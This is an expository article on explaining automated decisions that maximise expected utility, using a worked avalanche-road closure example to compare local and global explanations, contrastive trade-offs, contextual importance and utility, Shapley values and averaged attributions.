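# Global and local interpretability of automated decisions based on expected utility and risk analysis

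## How an automated system decides by expected utility, and two ways to explain it

Some automated systems choose what to do by weighing each possible result by how likely it is and how good or bad it would be. This rule, maximising expected utility, comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose when results are uncertain. Engineers use a closely related method to assess the dangers of nuclear plants. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand why a system gives the outputs it gives. In systems that maximise expected utility, any single choice rests on a sum that a person can write out and check. It is often much harder to state or predict how the system will choose across all the situations it may meet, and this can be hard even for a person who knows exactly which quantity the system maximises.

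### Expected utility

An option is something the system can do. An outcome is a possible result, described in whatever detail its value depends on. Each outcome has a probability, which measures how likely it is if the system takes the option, and a utility, a number for how good or bad it is. The expected utility of an option is the average of its outcomes' utilities, with each utility weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* writes it, for an option $A$, as

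$$EU(A)=\sum_{o\in O}P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where $O$ is the set of outcomes, $P_A(o)$ the probability of outcome $o$ given $A$, and $U(o)$ its utility. The system works this out for every option and takes the one with the highest total.

The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it has utility 5 in any weather. Leaving it has utility 0 in rain and 10 in dry weather, which averages to 4, so the walker should carry it. If the three utilities are changed to 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes stays the same (dry and unencumbered is best, wet is worst), but leaving the umbrella now averages 4.4 against 4 for carrying it, so the walker should leave it. The distances between utilities therefore matter as well as their order. Changing the unit or the zero point, by multiplying every utility by the same positive number or adding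 the same constant to each, does not affect any choice.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard defence of assigning each outcome a number and averaging in 1944, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets it out. Their theorem concerns an agent who compares lotteries, which are options with stated probabilities, and it puts four conditions on the agent's preferences. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness). Its preferences do not run in circles (transitivity). If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity). Mixing the same third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them (independence). The preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function, fixed except for its unit and zero, on which the agent always prefers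 the lottery with the higher expected utility. Such an agent behaves as if it maximised expected utility, whether or not it contains any utilities, so someone who tries to explain a system by the numbers inside it may find no utilities there. The theorem also takes the probabilities as given. In 1954, Leonard Savage stated conditions under which preferences alone fix both the probabilities and the utilities. Expected utility remains the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, though the encyclopedia's later survey of its rivals, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four standing challenges: infinite value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

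### Risk analysis as a special case

"Risk" has several technical meanings. In professional risk analysis it usually means the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, so if severity is measured in deaths, the risk is the expected number of deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces this usage to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, calls the underlying model "objectivist expected utility": the probabilities represent frequencies or physical propensities, and utility is a linear function of some objective quantity, so fifty deaths count fifty times as much as one. If utility is defined as the negative of loss, minimising expected loss is the same as maximising expected utility.

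This linearity is a substantive assumption, though. Suppose one option carries a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies, and another a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005, so the calculation favours the second. A planner who would accept a somewhat higher average to avoid a disaster cannot express that preference in this calculation. The calculation also needs probabilities, which, as Hansson points out, people hardly ever know with certainty outside textbook cases with dice and coins. An analyst who treats them as known has already simplified the decision. The numbers in the sum are estimates, and an explanation that quotes them repeats any errors in them.

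### A mountain road

In an invented example, a road runs beneath an avalanche slope, and each morning an automated system either closes it for the day or leaves it open. The system's inputs are $p$, the estimated probability that an avalanche will reach the road, and $n$, the number of vehicles expected. The losses, in a common unit, are as follows:

| | Avalanche (probability $p$) | No avalanche (probability $1-p$) |
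|---|---|---|
| Leave open | $5n$ | $0$ |
| Close | $10+0.1n$ | $10+0.1n$ |

With 100 vehicles, the loss is 500 if an avalanche hits the open road and 20 if the road is closed. The expected loss from leaving the road open is therefore $500p$, where $p$ is the probability of an avalanche. This equals 20 when $p=20/500=0.04$, and the system closes the road when $p$ is higher. If this morning's estimate of $p$ is 0.06, the expected loss is 30 for leaving the road open and 20 for closing it, so the system closes it.

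As in the umbrella example, the decision depends on how bad the outcomes are, not just on their order. Suppose the loss from an avalanche on the open road were 50 instead of 500. A quiet open road would still be best, a closure next and an avalanche on the open road worst. But the system would now close the road only if the probability of an avalanche were above 0.4, so at 0.06 it would leave the road open. Both versions rank an avalanche as worse than a closure, so that ranking doesn't explain either one's decision. The threshold is set by the ratio of the closure's loss to the avalanche's, originally 20 to 500, which is the same in any unit.

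### Local and global explanation

An explanation can cover one decision or the whole system. Drawing on earlier work, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) define both cases in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*. Interpretability is global when a person can understand the whole logic of a model and follow the reasoning that leads to all its possible outcomes, and local when a person can understand only the reasons for one specific decision. The researchers also remark that most of the work they reviewed only implied which kind of interpretability it offered.

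In the road example, the comparison of 30 with 20 is a local explanation. Given the inputs, it fully explains this morning's closure, but it doesn't cover tomorrow's decision. It also doesn't explain the estimate of 0.06. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) treats explaining an estimate as a separate task from explaining behaviour, and a driver who doubts the closure may in fact doubt the forecast. The threshold of 0.04 is a global explanation for days with 100 vehicles, because it covers every value that $p$ could take on such a day. With 20 vehicles, however, an avalanche on the open road costs 100 and closing costs 12, so the threshold rises to 0.12 and the road stays open at the same estimate of 0.06. Whether an explanation counts as global depends on the range of situations being considered, so it is worth asking what range a global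 explanation covers.

A global explanation can be easier to find than a local one. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024), which measures interpretability by how much computation it takes to find an explanation, reports that this is so for neural networks and decision trees when the explanation is the smallest set of inputs that determines the output. Finding the smallest set that does so in general is computationally simpler than finding the smallest set for one case. In the road example, the decision in general depends on both $p$ and $n$. When $p$ is 0.01, however, $p$ alone determines it, because the expected loss from staying open is then $0.05n$, which is less than the cost of closing at any level of traffic. The statement "the decision depends on the avalanche probability and the traffic" is a global explanation of a sort, but it is almost no help in predicting what the system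 will do.

A similar worry applies to the SIR model of epidemics, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives as an example of global explanation. A few differential equations, with two rates that govern how people pass from one state to the next, determine the whole course of the disease. The equations explain the system, but a reader who wants to know what will happen next month still has to choose the rates and run the simulation.

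### Knowing the objective and knowing the behaviour

Global explanations can themselves be divided into two kinds. An objective-level explanation states the probabilities and utilities the system works from, such as the road's loss table together with the rule "minimise expected loss". A behaviour-level explanation lets a person predict which option the system will pick, such as "With 100 vehicles it closes above 0.04". The road example is simple because a single division leads from the first explanation to the second.

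Knowing the system's objective is rarely enough to predict its decisions. The system minimises expected loss in every decision it makes, so a person who knows only that can't tell whether the road will be open tomorrow. Adding the loss table helps only if the person also knows $p$. If $p$ comes from a forecasting model that uses snow depth, wind and temperature, a duty officer who fully understands the objective and sees fresh snow through the window may still be unable to predict the decision.

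The closest thing in the literature to a general argument for this gap comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward there does the work of utility, and the system's complete rule for acting is its policy. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, suggest that reward functions may be easier to understand than policies. They borrow an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. A friend drives him to the airport in a strange city; he cannot predict a single turn, yet he can predict that they will arrive at the airport. Michaud and colleagues expect the gap to widen, since human objectives should grow more complicated slowly if at all, while the means that capable systems use to reach them could grow complicated fast. That is an expectation backed by an example, and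 they do not measure it. It does fit how theorists now describe advanced agents. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) a coding agent that maintains a company's software applies whichever policy maximises

$$\sum_{o\in\mathcal{O}}\rho^*(o\mid\pi)\,\hat r(o)$$

where $\pi$ is a policy, $\rho^*(o\mid\pi)$ the probability of outcome $o$ under it, and $\hat r$ the reward. This is the expected-utility formula again, with a complete way of behaving in the place of a single act. As a statement of the objective it leaves nothing out, and nobody could work out from it which test the agent will run next.

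Even a very simple objective can have effects that the people who wrote it didn't expect. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical case in which engineers encode "drive safely" as "always cede the right of way". Anybody can understand that rule, but a car that follows it may never turn at a busy intersection.

Behaviour can also be predictable while the objective is wrong. Michaud and colleagues trained a reward function for a small grid world in which an agent earns 1 for reaching and covering a goal block and 0 otherwise. They then tested the function on handmade images. With the goal block deleted, it returned a value close to 1, as if the agent had just reached the goal. With two goal blocks and the agent on one of them, it returned roughly 0. The function had learned to give a low value to any image with a visible goal block. This matched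 the true reward in the training world, where an agent that reaches the block hides it. In a new world with two goals, the learned values differed considerably from the true ones, yet agents trained on either reward did almost equally well. Michaud and colleagues explain that behaviour would differ badly in a world containing an object that deletes all the goal blocks, because the learned reward would send the agent straight to that object.

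In the road example too, a system that counted every closure as a loss of 20 would make the same decisions as the original on every day with 100 vehicles. On a day with 20 vehicles, it would close the road only at a probability above 0.20, while the original closes it above 0.12.

Researchers who test explanations on people now treat the two kinds of knowledge separately. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe one test in which a participant sees a situation and an explanation and must predict what the agent will do next. In another, the researchers train several agents on different rewards, and the participant must pick an agent's goal from a list. For example, a soldier in a simple game might be trying to protect a villager, only hunt skeletons, or get killed as fast as possible. They note that researchers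 learn little from predictions of the next action when a task takes hundreds or thousands of actions, and that the goal test suits explanations that cover more than the present moment. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) uses the goal test in a user study because the reward used in training provides a correct answer to score against. An explanation that does well on one test may not do well on the other.

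The earlier study *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) shows how laypeople express objective-level understanding. In it, 46 participants described the agent as trying to maximise its score, and 36 of them had been in groups that saw its rewards. One wrote that "whichever overall value is greater will be the action that the agent takes," which is correct but would be equally true of any agent that maximises something.

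People seem to want broader explanations. In a user study in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), participants compared explanations in pairs and preferred those that addressed the agent's strategy and gave plenty of information. But a preference is weak evidence that an explanation works. Gyevnar and Towers object to this kind of measure, which records users' opinions but not whether the explanation helped them do anything.

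### Who wants which

A driver turned back at the barrier wants to know why the road is closed today. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of interpretability for language models, assigns local explanations to end users because they are concerned with decisions that affect them directly. In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) describe a bank that tells a rejected applicant that the algorithm's answer was no. That may be a reason, but in their view a reason becomes an explanation only if it bears on what the person wanted to know and lets her act in a more informed way. "Closing had the higher expected utility" does neither for the driver. "The avalanche chance is 6 per cent, and with this much traffic the road closes above 4" is much better, because she can check the forecast before she sets out tomorrow. The threshold in that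 answer comes from the behaviour-level explanation.

The operator has to roster crews and warn the villages up the valley, so she first needs the behaviour-level account, which tells her at what forecast the road will close and on which days the usual threshold does not apply. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) compares the global information that the then proposed European AI Act would require for high-risk systems to the leaflet in a box of medicine, which lists dosages, counter-indications and side effects. A patient can use the leaflet without understanding the chemistry.

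An auditor also needs the objective, to judge whether 5 per vehicle is a defensible charge for an avalanche on an open road. Shen and colleagues examined two checklists that public bodies use when they buy AI systems and found criteria of all these kinds. They place global explanations under inspection and oversight, local ones under the individual decision, and the design of objectives under its own heading. One question they leave open is whether anyone can efficiently identify, in terms a person can follow, where two reward functions would lead to different behaviour. The auditor's task is harder still when the owner does not disclose the objective. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) addresses that case using only observations of what the agent does in which states. For the road, these would be a log of forecasts, traffic counts and closures. If every day in the log had 100 vehicles,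 the auditor could not distinguish a flat charge of 20 from the true charge of $10+0.1n$. She would need a quiet day with a forecast between 0.12 and 0.20 to tell them apart.

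## Explaining one decision, and how far that explanation reaches

Suppose the automated system gains a third option. Besides leaving the road open or closing it, it can send traffic through in an escorted convoy. On a day with 100 vehicles, the convoy incurs a loss of 8, plus a further 100 if an avalanche comes. If the probability of an avalanche is $p$, the expected loss is $500p$ for the open road, $8+100p$ for the convoy and 20 for closing. The open road is therefore best when $p$ is below 0.02, the convoy from 0.02 to 0.12, and closing above 0.12. This morning's estimate of $p$ is 0.06. At that estimate, the system closed the road when it had two options but runs the convoy when it has three, even though the expected loss from closing is unchanged.

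### From the sum to an explanation

To explain the choice of the convoy, an analyst first lists all the options, because the choice depends on all of them. The comparison of 20 for closing with 30 for staying open is still correct, but it no longer determines the decision. Next she splits each expected loss into the loss from disruption, which arises whether or not an avalanche comes, and the expected loss from an avalanche.

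| At $p=0.06$ | Disruption | Expected avalanche loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave open | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Convoy | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Close | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Then she compares the convoy with the runner-up. Closing would remove the expected avalanche loss of 6 but add 12 in disruption, so the convoy is better by 6.

Finally she works out how far each input must move before the choice changes. The system closes the road if $p$ rises above 0.12 and leaves it open if $p$ falls below 0.02. The second threshold is nearer, so the smallest change in $p$ that alters the decision leads to the open road, which has the worst total in the table. Comparing the convoy with only the runner-up would have missed this. The convoy also stops being the best option if its fixed cost rises above 14, its avalanche loss rises above 200, or the cost of closing falls below 14. Each threshold assumes that the other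 inputs stay fixed. The convoy is still best if $p$ rises to 0.09 or its avalanche loss rises to 150, but if both happen, its total rises to 21.5 and the system closes the road.

Garlan (2021), in *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making*, sets out a similar order for robots that plan under uncertainty: the goal, the choice, its expected consequences, the reasonable alternatives, the reasons for rejecting them, and the effect of different priorities. The last item covers only priorities, but for the road decision the effect of a different probability matters at least as much, because the forecast is likely to be the disputed number. Cox (2021), in *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions*, also asks for a causal account of why the recommended action makes the preferred outcomes more likely, which arithmetic on the table cannot supply. The difference between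 the convoy's 100 and the open road's 500 rests on a claim about how an escort affects exposed traffic, and a sceptical driver could reasonably ask what supports it.

### Contrasting the trade-offs

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?" According to *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, the difficulty is identifying the alternative the questioner has in mind. A driver who asks "why a convoy?" probably expected an open road, but a villager who has seen the slope may have expected a closure and needs a different answer to the same question.

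Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, get round the guesswork by searching for alternatives one attribute at a time, an attribute being one respect in which outcomes have value. Their robot crosses a building and tries to keep down its travel time, its collisions and its intrusions into private areas. The planner minimises the expected total of

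$$C(s,a)=\sum_i k_i\,QA_i(s,a)$$

where $QA_i(s,a)$ is the expected amount of attribute $i$ that results from action $a$ in situation $s$, and the weight $k_i$ is the price of one unit of it. Once the planner has its best plan, it solves the problem again for each attribute. This time it puts very little weight on attribute $i$ in the sum and requires instead that the plan's expected amount of $i$ be lower than before by a chosen margin. If such a plan exists, the robot presents it as an alternative: it could save this much time by that route, but the route would bring this many more expected collisions, and the saving is not worth the increase. If none exists, the user learns that the attribute is already at its best. The margin needs care, since too small a margin produces alternatives almost identical to the plan, and the user learns little from them.

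For the road, this search finds both rejected options. Closing the road has a lower avalanche loss than the convoy, and leaving it open causes less disruption. A reader who knows the amounts in the table but not their weights can use these two comparisons to narrow down the weights. The system chose the convoy over closing, so 6 units of avalanche loss must count for less than 12 of disruption. It also chose the convoy over the open road, so 24 units of avalanche loss must count for more than 8 of disruption. A unit of avalanche loss therefore weighs between a third of a unit of disruption and two units. The true ratio is 1, but the reader cannot work that out from this decision alone.

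Sukkerd and colleagues tested their explanations on 99 people. Each participant received a price list, such as a dollar per second of travel time, and judged for each of three buildings whether the robot's proposed route was the best one at those prices. In half of the scenarios the robot had planned with different prices. Everybody saw the route and its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, and 50 of the 99 also saw the contrastive explanations. The odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times as high with the explanations (95 per cent interval 2.0 to 7.1). The probability rose by a smaller factor. For a typical participant and question, the fitted coefficients imply a rise from about 68 to 89 per cent when the route was the best one, and from about 44 to 75 per cent when it was not. The second rise matters more because Garlan reports that people without explanations tended to agree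 with the robot, which leads them to accept the wrong route when it has planned with different prices.

The study supports using the method to judge an existing plan. Participants did not have to predict the robot's route through a new building, so the result is no evidence that they learned how it would behave elsewhere.

### How much an input matters, and how favourable it is

Trade-offs between attributes are well suited to contrastive explanations, but a person may instead want to know which of the system's inputs mattered. Interest in explaining computer advice goes back decades. *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (Främling, 2023) cites a 1975 paper on the explanation facilities of MYCIN, a medical consultation program. Främling's own method, Contextual Importance and Utility, dates from 1992. According to *Contextual Importance and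 Utility in Python* (2024), he developed it to explain the recommendations of decision-support systems, and it takes its notion of utility from decision theory.

The theory in question values an outcome by a weighted sum, $u=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(x_i)$. Främling's illustration is a student's average grade. The weight of a course is its number of credits, and its utility is how well the student did in it. Those are separate facts, and a student who wants to raise her average needs both. In a model that is not a weighted sum there are no fixed weights to read off, so Främling estimates the two quantities for the case at hand by varying one input and watching the output:

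$$CI_i(x)=\frac{u_i^{\max}(x)-u_i^{\min}(x)}{u^{\max}-u^{\min}}\qquad CU_i(x)=\frac{u(x)-u_i^{\min}(x)}{u_i^{\max}(x)-u_i^{\min}(x)}$$

Here $u(x)$ is the utility of the current output. The values $u_i^{\max}(x)$ and $u_i^{\min}(x)$ are the highest and lowest utilities possible when only input $i$ varies, and $u^{\max}$ and $u^{\min}$ are the extremes when all inputs vary. Contextual importance ($CI$) is the share of the utility's full range that input $i$ can produce by itself in this case. Contextual utility ($CU$) is how close the input's current value comes to the best it could be.

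On the road, the analyst must be careful about which output she explains. If she takes the expected utility of closing, the importance of $p$ is zero, because closing costs 20 at any probability. Yet $p$ decides whether the road closes. She needs an output that reflects the comparison, such as the convoy's lead over its closest rival:

$$m(p)=\min(500p,\,20)-(8+100p)$$

Let $p$ range from 0 to 0.2. The lead rises from −8 at $p=0$ to 8 at $p=0.04$, then falls back to −8 at $p=0.2$. At the current value, $p=0.06$, the lead is 6. The importance of $p$ is 1, since nothing else varies, and its utility is $(6+8)/(8+8)=0.875$. A different forecast could therefore reverse the decision, but the current one suits the convoy well.

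Contextual utility is a good summary, but it doesn't show whether a higher value would help or hurt. The contextual utility of $p$ is 0.5 at both thresholds, 0.02 and 0.12, but a rising forecast helps the convoy at 0.02 and counts against it at 0.12. Westberg and Främling (2021), in *Cognitive Perspectives on Context-based Decisions and Explanations*, give trousers as a similar example, because a pair can be too large or too small. Contextual utility also depends on the range allowed for $p$. If $p$ can go up to 1, its contextual utility at 0.06 becomes 0.98, though the decision and the forecast are the same.

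Främling keeps CI and CU separate because other methods merge them into one number, which he calls influence. It measures how far an input pushes the output above or below a baseline. He calculates it as $CI\times(CU-\phi_0)$, with the baseline $\phi_0$ set to 0.5. He tested the difference on the function $0.4x_1+0.3x_2+0.2x_3+0.1x_4$ with every input at its average of 0.5. The importance of $x_1$ was 0.4 and its influence was zero. Two popular influence methods, Shapley values and LIME, gave estimates so close to zero that the sign changed at random between runs. Some of that instability comes from sampling, and an exact calculation would remove it. The influence would still be zero, which is correct as a measure of departure from average but of little use to somebody who wants to know what could change the outcome.

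### Shapley values and the choice of comparison

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. In an explanation the inputs are the members and the output is the winnings. With $d$ inputs, the share of input $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $D$ is the set of all inputs and $v(S)$ is the average output when the inputs in $S$ keep their present values and the rest vary over some reference set of cases. The formula adds $j$ to every possible group of the other inputs and averages the differences it makes. The shares sum to the gap between the present output and the average one. Researchers value the method because it is the only one of its type that satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, for instance that an input which never makes a difference gets zero.

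With one varying input, the Shapley value is the current output minus the average output. Suppose $p$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The convoy's average lead is then 0, so the Shapley value of $p$ is 6 this morning. It would be 0 on a morning when $p$ was 0.02 or 0.12, even though the slightest movement in the forecast would then change the decision.

More inputs cause further problems. Amoukou and Brunel (2026) point out in *Regional Explanations* that an input can raise the output in some groups and lower it in others, so that these differences cancel within a single case. They also consider a model that uses $x_1$ and $x_2$ when a switch $x_6$ is negative, and $x_3$ and $x_4$ when it is positive. For a case with a negative switch, $x_3$ has no effect on the output, but its Shapley value can still differ from zero because some groups in the formula let the switch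 vary and so include the half of the model that this case never used.

A system that picks the best of several options has many switches of this kind. At $p=0.06$, the second-best option after the convoy is closing the road, so a small change in the losses from leaving it open doesn't affect the convoy's lead. If those losses varied from day to day, the formula would generally still give them some credit, because they matter on mornings when $p$ is low.

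Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, argues that the person asking for an explanation should influence the choice of reference set. He describes a loan applicant, Ruth, whose predicted chance of success is 0.73 at a bank that requires 0.74. The average in the data is 0.70, so ordinary Shapley values explain why Ruth did slightly better than average, but she wants to know why she failed. Comparing her with successful applicants who share her demographic characteristics shows that the size of her loan helped a little but its length hurt her, and she could change the length.

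Watson makes the choice of comparison itself a problem in expected utility. For a comparison case $\tilde z$ he defines

$$r(\tilde z)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim p}\bigl[u(a^*,h)\mid\phi(\tilde z)\bigr]$$

In this formula $h$ is a possible state of the world, $p$ now stands for the recipient's own beliefs, $u$ for her own utilities, and $a^*$ for the action she would take after seeing the attributions $\phi(\tilde z)$. The best comparison group is the one with the highest average $r$. Two patients in his paper, Bert and Ernie, have identical medical records, but Bert will not give up bread and Ernie will not give up meat. Bert's explanation puts most weight on body mass, which a low-fat diet would reduce, while Ernie's puts most on blood pressure, which suits a low-carbohydrate diet. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* describes a related proposal, by Ziyang Guo, Berk Ustun and a co-author, to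 use statistical decision theory to design and evaluate explanations for a specific purpose.

Watson raises the objection that people will shop for the explanation they like. He replies that the comparison group a user asks for may be empty, that small groups give visibly unstable results, and that users can be made to disclose their settings. These are fair points about deliberate abuse, but they do less to address a problem with the criterion itself, which measures expected utility by the recipient's own beliefs. In another of Watson's examples, a defendant considers suing the makers of a risk score. Suing is worth 5 to him if the score is biased and −1 if it is not, so its expected utility is 2 if he thinks the chance of bias is 50 per cent and 3.2 if he thinks it is 70 per cent. Watson prefers the comparison that makes bias look more likely, because it leads to the same action with a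 higher expected reward. But a comparison could raise the expected reward by making the defendant more confident without making him better informed.

Stating the comparison is still useful in the road example. $p$ contributes 10 to the convoy's lead whether the analyst compares against days when the road was open or days when it was closed. But the forecast is higher than usual in the first case and lower in the second, so the number is useless to a driver who doesn't know which days the analyst chose.

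### Adding up local explanations

An operator with a year of explained decisions might hope to combine them to explain the whole system. The usual way is to average the importance scores into a single list for all cases, which is the kind of global explanation that *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) describes.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a decision by fitting a weighted sum to the model's outputs near one case and reporting the weights. Near any given morning, the weight on $p$ is roughly the slope of the convoy's lead. Below 4 per cent, each extra percentage point of avalanche risk adds 4 to the lead, because the rival option is an open road, which becomes more dangerous. Above 4 per cent, each extra point reduces the lead by 1. If $p$ is spread evenly from 0 to 20 per cent, the slope is 4 on a fifth of the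 mornings and −1 on the rest, so the average is zero. That average would wrongly suggest that the forecast has no effect on whether the convoy runs, even though nothing else in the example varies.

The cancellation occurs only for the middle option. For closing, the same average is 1.4 per percentage point, which correctly suggests that a higher risk favours closure. Averaging can preserve the effect for two extreme options but cancel it out for a compromise between them.

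Analysts usually take the absolute values of Shapley values before averaging them, because when the inputs are independent, the signed values for each input average to zero over the reference set. In the road example, the forecast's average absolute value is 4, so it counts as important. But an operator cannot tell from this figure that the convoy runs at middling probabilities, or use it to schedule a crew.

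Different averages also disagree. Främling compared three on a model that predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. Capital gains accounted for about 10 per cent of the importance when he measured how much the model's errors grew after shuffling that input, 30 per cent by average contextual importance and 14 per cent by average Shapley value. As he acknowledges for a similar comparison, the measures use different definitions, so none is the right answer. An average can also be far from the value for a particular case. On the Titanic data, the average contextual importance of age was 0.23, but for one eight-year-old boy it was 0.64.

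In *Why model why?*, Dieber and Kirrane (2020) combined local explanations by hand. They trained four models to predict rain in Australia, ran LIME on fifty cases for each, and tallied the 200 results in a spreadsheet. Afternoon humidity ranked first in all fifty cases for one model, in 42 and 38 for two others, and in 21 for the fourth, where rainfall ranked first in 22. The tally indicates which inputs the models rely on, but not at what humidity a forecast changes from dry to wet. Dieber and Kirrane judged LIME less effective globally than locally, complained of hours of copying and pasting, and found no benchmark for how many cases are enough. *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (2020), which pursues aggregation as a middle way between local and global methods, also concedes that local methods cannot validate the full model.

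One remedy is to average over smaller groups of cases. Amoukou and Brunel group cases whose inputs have similar importance and compute a global measure within each group. A cruder version would group the road's mornings by slope, below and above 4 per cent, which would stop the cancellation. But the system's decision doesn't change at 4 per cent. It chooses the convoy on both sides, and only the second-best option changes, from opening the road to closing it. Cases with similar attributions also need not lead to the same decision.

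Another remedy is to replace the average with examples chosen for coverage. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020) proposes explaining only the critical states on a robot's route, where the choice of action matters most, because a large model may contain hundreds of thousands of states. For the road, three example mornings would be enough: one at 0.01 with the road open, one at 0.06 with a convoy and one at 0.15 with the road closed. An operator who assumes each new day will bring the same decision as the most similar example is right on 85 per cent of days. She expects the convoy between 0.035 and 0.105, and is wrong when a day's value falls between one of those limits and the true threshold. She could not predict the decisions from the averaged slope.

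If each example comes with the thresholds from the analyst's last step, the operator needs only one of the three. The explanation for 0.06 contains both 0.02 and 0.12, which together give the whole rule for days with 100 vehicles. The explanation for 0.15 contains only 0.12, so it would not be enough on its own. One example can be enough because only $p$ varies and each option is best over a single interval of $p$. If traffic also varies, the thresholds change, as they did with two options, and the operator would need examples that cover combinations of forecast and traffic.

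## Checking whether the model's structure allows a global explanation

Few systems are as simple as the road with 100 vehicles, where only the avalanche probability $p$ varied. The model's structure is therefore worth checking before anybody spends months on a global explanation. Some structures make it impossible to describe briefly what the system will do, and one common feature allows more than one explanation of why it does it.

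### Inputs that multiply each other

Expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities. If the inputs affect both, no input has a fixed weight. With two options, the system closes the road when $5np$, the expected loss from leaving it open, exceeds $10+0.1n$, the cost of closing it. Dividing both sides by $5n$ gives the threshold for any level of traffic:

$$p>\frac{2}{n}+0.02$$

This gives the earlier thresholds of 0.12 for 20 vehicles and 0.04 for 100, and a lower threshold of 0.024 for 500. The threshold never falls as low as 0.02, because at that probability each extra vehicle adds as much to the cost of closing as to the expected loss from staying open. The fixed cost of 10 then always makes staying open the better choice.

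Closing's lead over staying open is $5np-0.1n-10$, where $n$ is the number of vehicles and $p$ is the avalanche probability. An extra percentage point of avalanche probability raises the lead by 1 with 20 vehicles and by 25 with 500. An extra vehicle raises it by 0.2 when $p$ is 0.06 but lowers it by 0.05 when $p$ is 0.01. Heavy traffic therefore favours closing on some days and staying open on others, and no score sheet with fixed points per vehicle and per percentage point can reproduce the rule.

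A rule that contains a multiplication can still be explained globally. The inequality rearranges to $n(p-0.02)>2$, which a duty officer can learn as a recipe: subtract 0.02 from the avalanche probability, multiply by the number of vehicles, and close the road if the result is more than 2. With a probability of 0.06 and 60 vehicles, the result is 2.4, so the road closes. The recipe works because the rule contains only one product, of two numbers she already has. If $p$ were instead the chance that the slope releases times the chance that the slide reaches the road, and the loss depended on how many people each vehicle carried, the effect of each input would depend on three others, and few people could do the calculation at the barrier.

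An analyst can test for this in advance. She changes one input by a fixed amount, records the change in the difference between the two expected utilities, and repeats this with the other inputs set to different values. If the change is always the same, the input has a fixed weight that she can report. If only the sign stays the same, she can still say which option an increase in the input favors. She can do neither for traffic, because the sign of its effect depends on the other inputs.

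### Options that compete

Picking the best of several options divides the possible situations into regions, one for each option. If $x$ stands for all the inputs together, the system chooses option $i$ in the region

$$R_i=\{x : EU_i(x)\ge EU_j(x)\ \text{for every other option } j\}$$

Ten options make 45 pairs, and the decision regions of any pair may share a border. An explanation of when one option is chosen therefore has to include the alternatives. For example, adding the convoy raised the closing threshold at 100 vehicles from 0.04 to 0.12, although the cost of a closure did not change.

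However, a new option never makes the system switch between two old ones, because the comparison between those two uses only their own expected utilities. So an operator with an out-of-date rule is wrong only on days when the new option is best. If one probability varies while the losses stay fixed, the expected loss of each option is a straight line in that probability. With ten options, the minimum of the ten lines has at most ten segments, so nine thresholds are always enough.

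With more inputs, the shape of the regions starts to matter. If every expected utility is a weighted sum of the inputs, the regions are convex, so when the system makes the same choice in two situations, it also makes that choice everywhere on the straight line between them. People rely on this property when they fill the gaps between familiar cases, but it can fail when expected utilities include products of inputs. The two-option system leaves the road open with 20 vehicles at a probability of 0.11, and also with 500 vehicles at 0.023. At the midpoint, with 260 vehicles at 0.0665, it closes the road because the probability is above the threshold of about 0.028. Staying open there has an expected loss of 86, against 36 for closing. An operator who had seen the road stay open in the first two cases would be wrong to assume that it would also stay open at the midpoint.

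### More situations than anyone can list

Twenty yes/no inputs allow $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ situations. Someone reading one decision per second without sleep would need twelve days to read them all. With ten more inputs, it would take 34 years. A computer can run through the million cases in seconds, so at this size the limit is how much a person can read.

Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, cite psychological research that people can handle only four or five interacting variables. They add that the number of values each input can take also matters, since $k$ inputs with $c$ values each have $c^k$ combinations. Five yes/no inputs have 32 combinations, but five inputs with four levels each have 1,024, which is too many to memorise.

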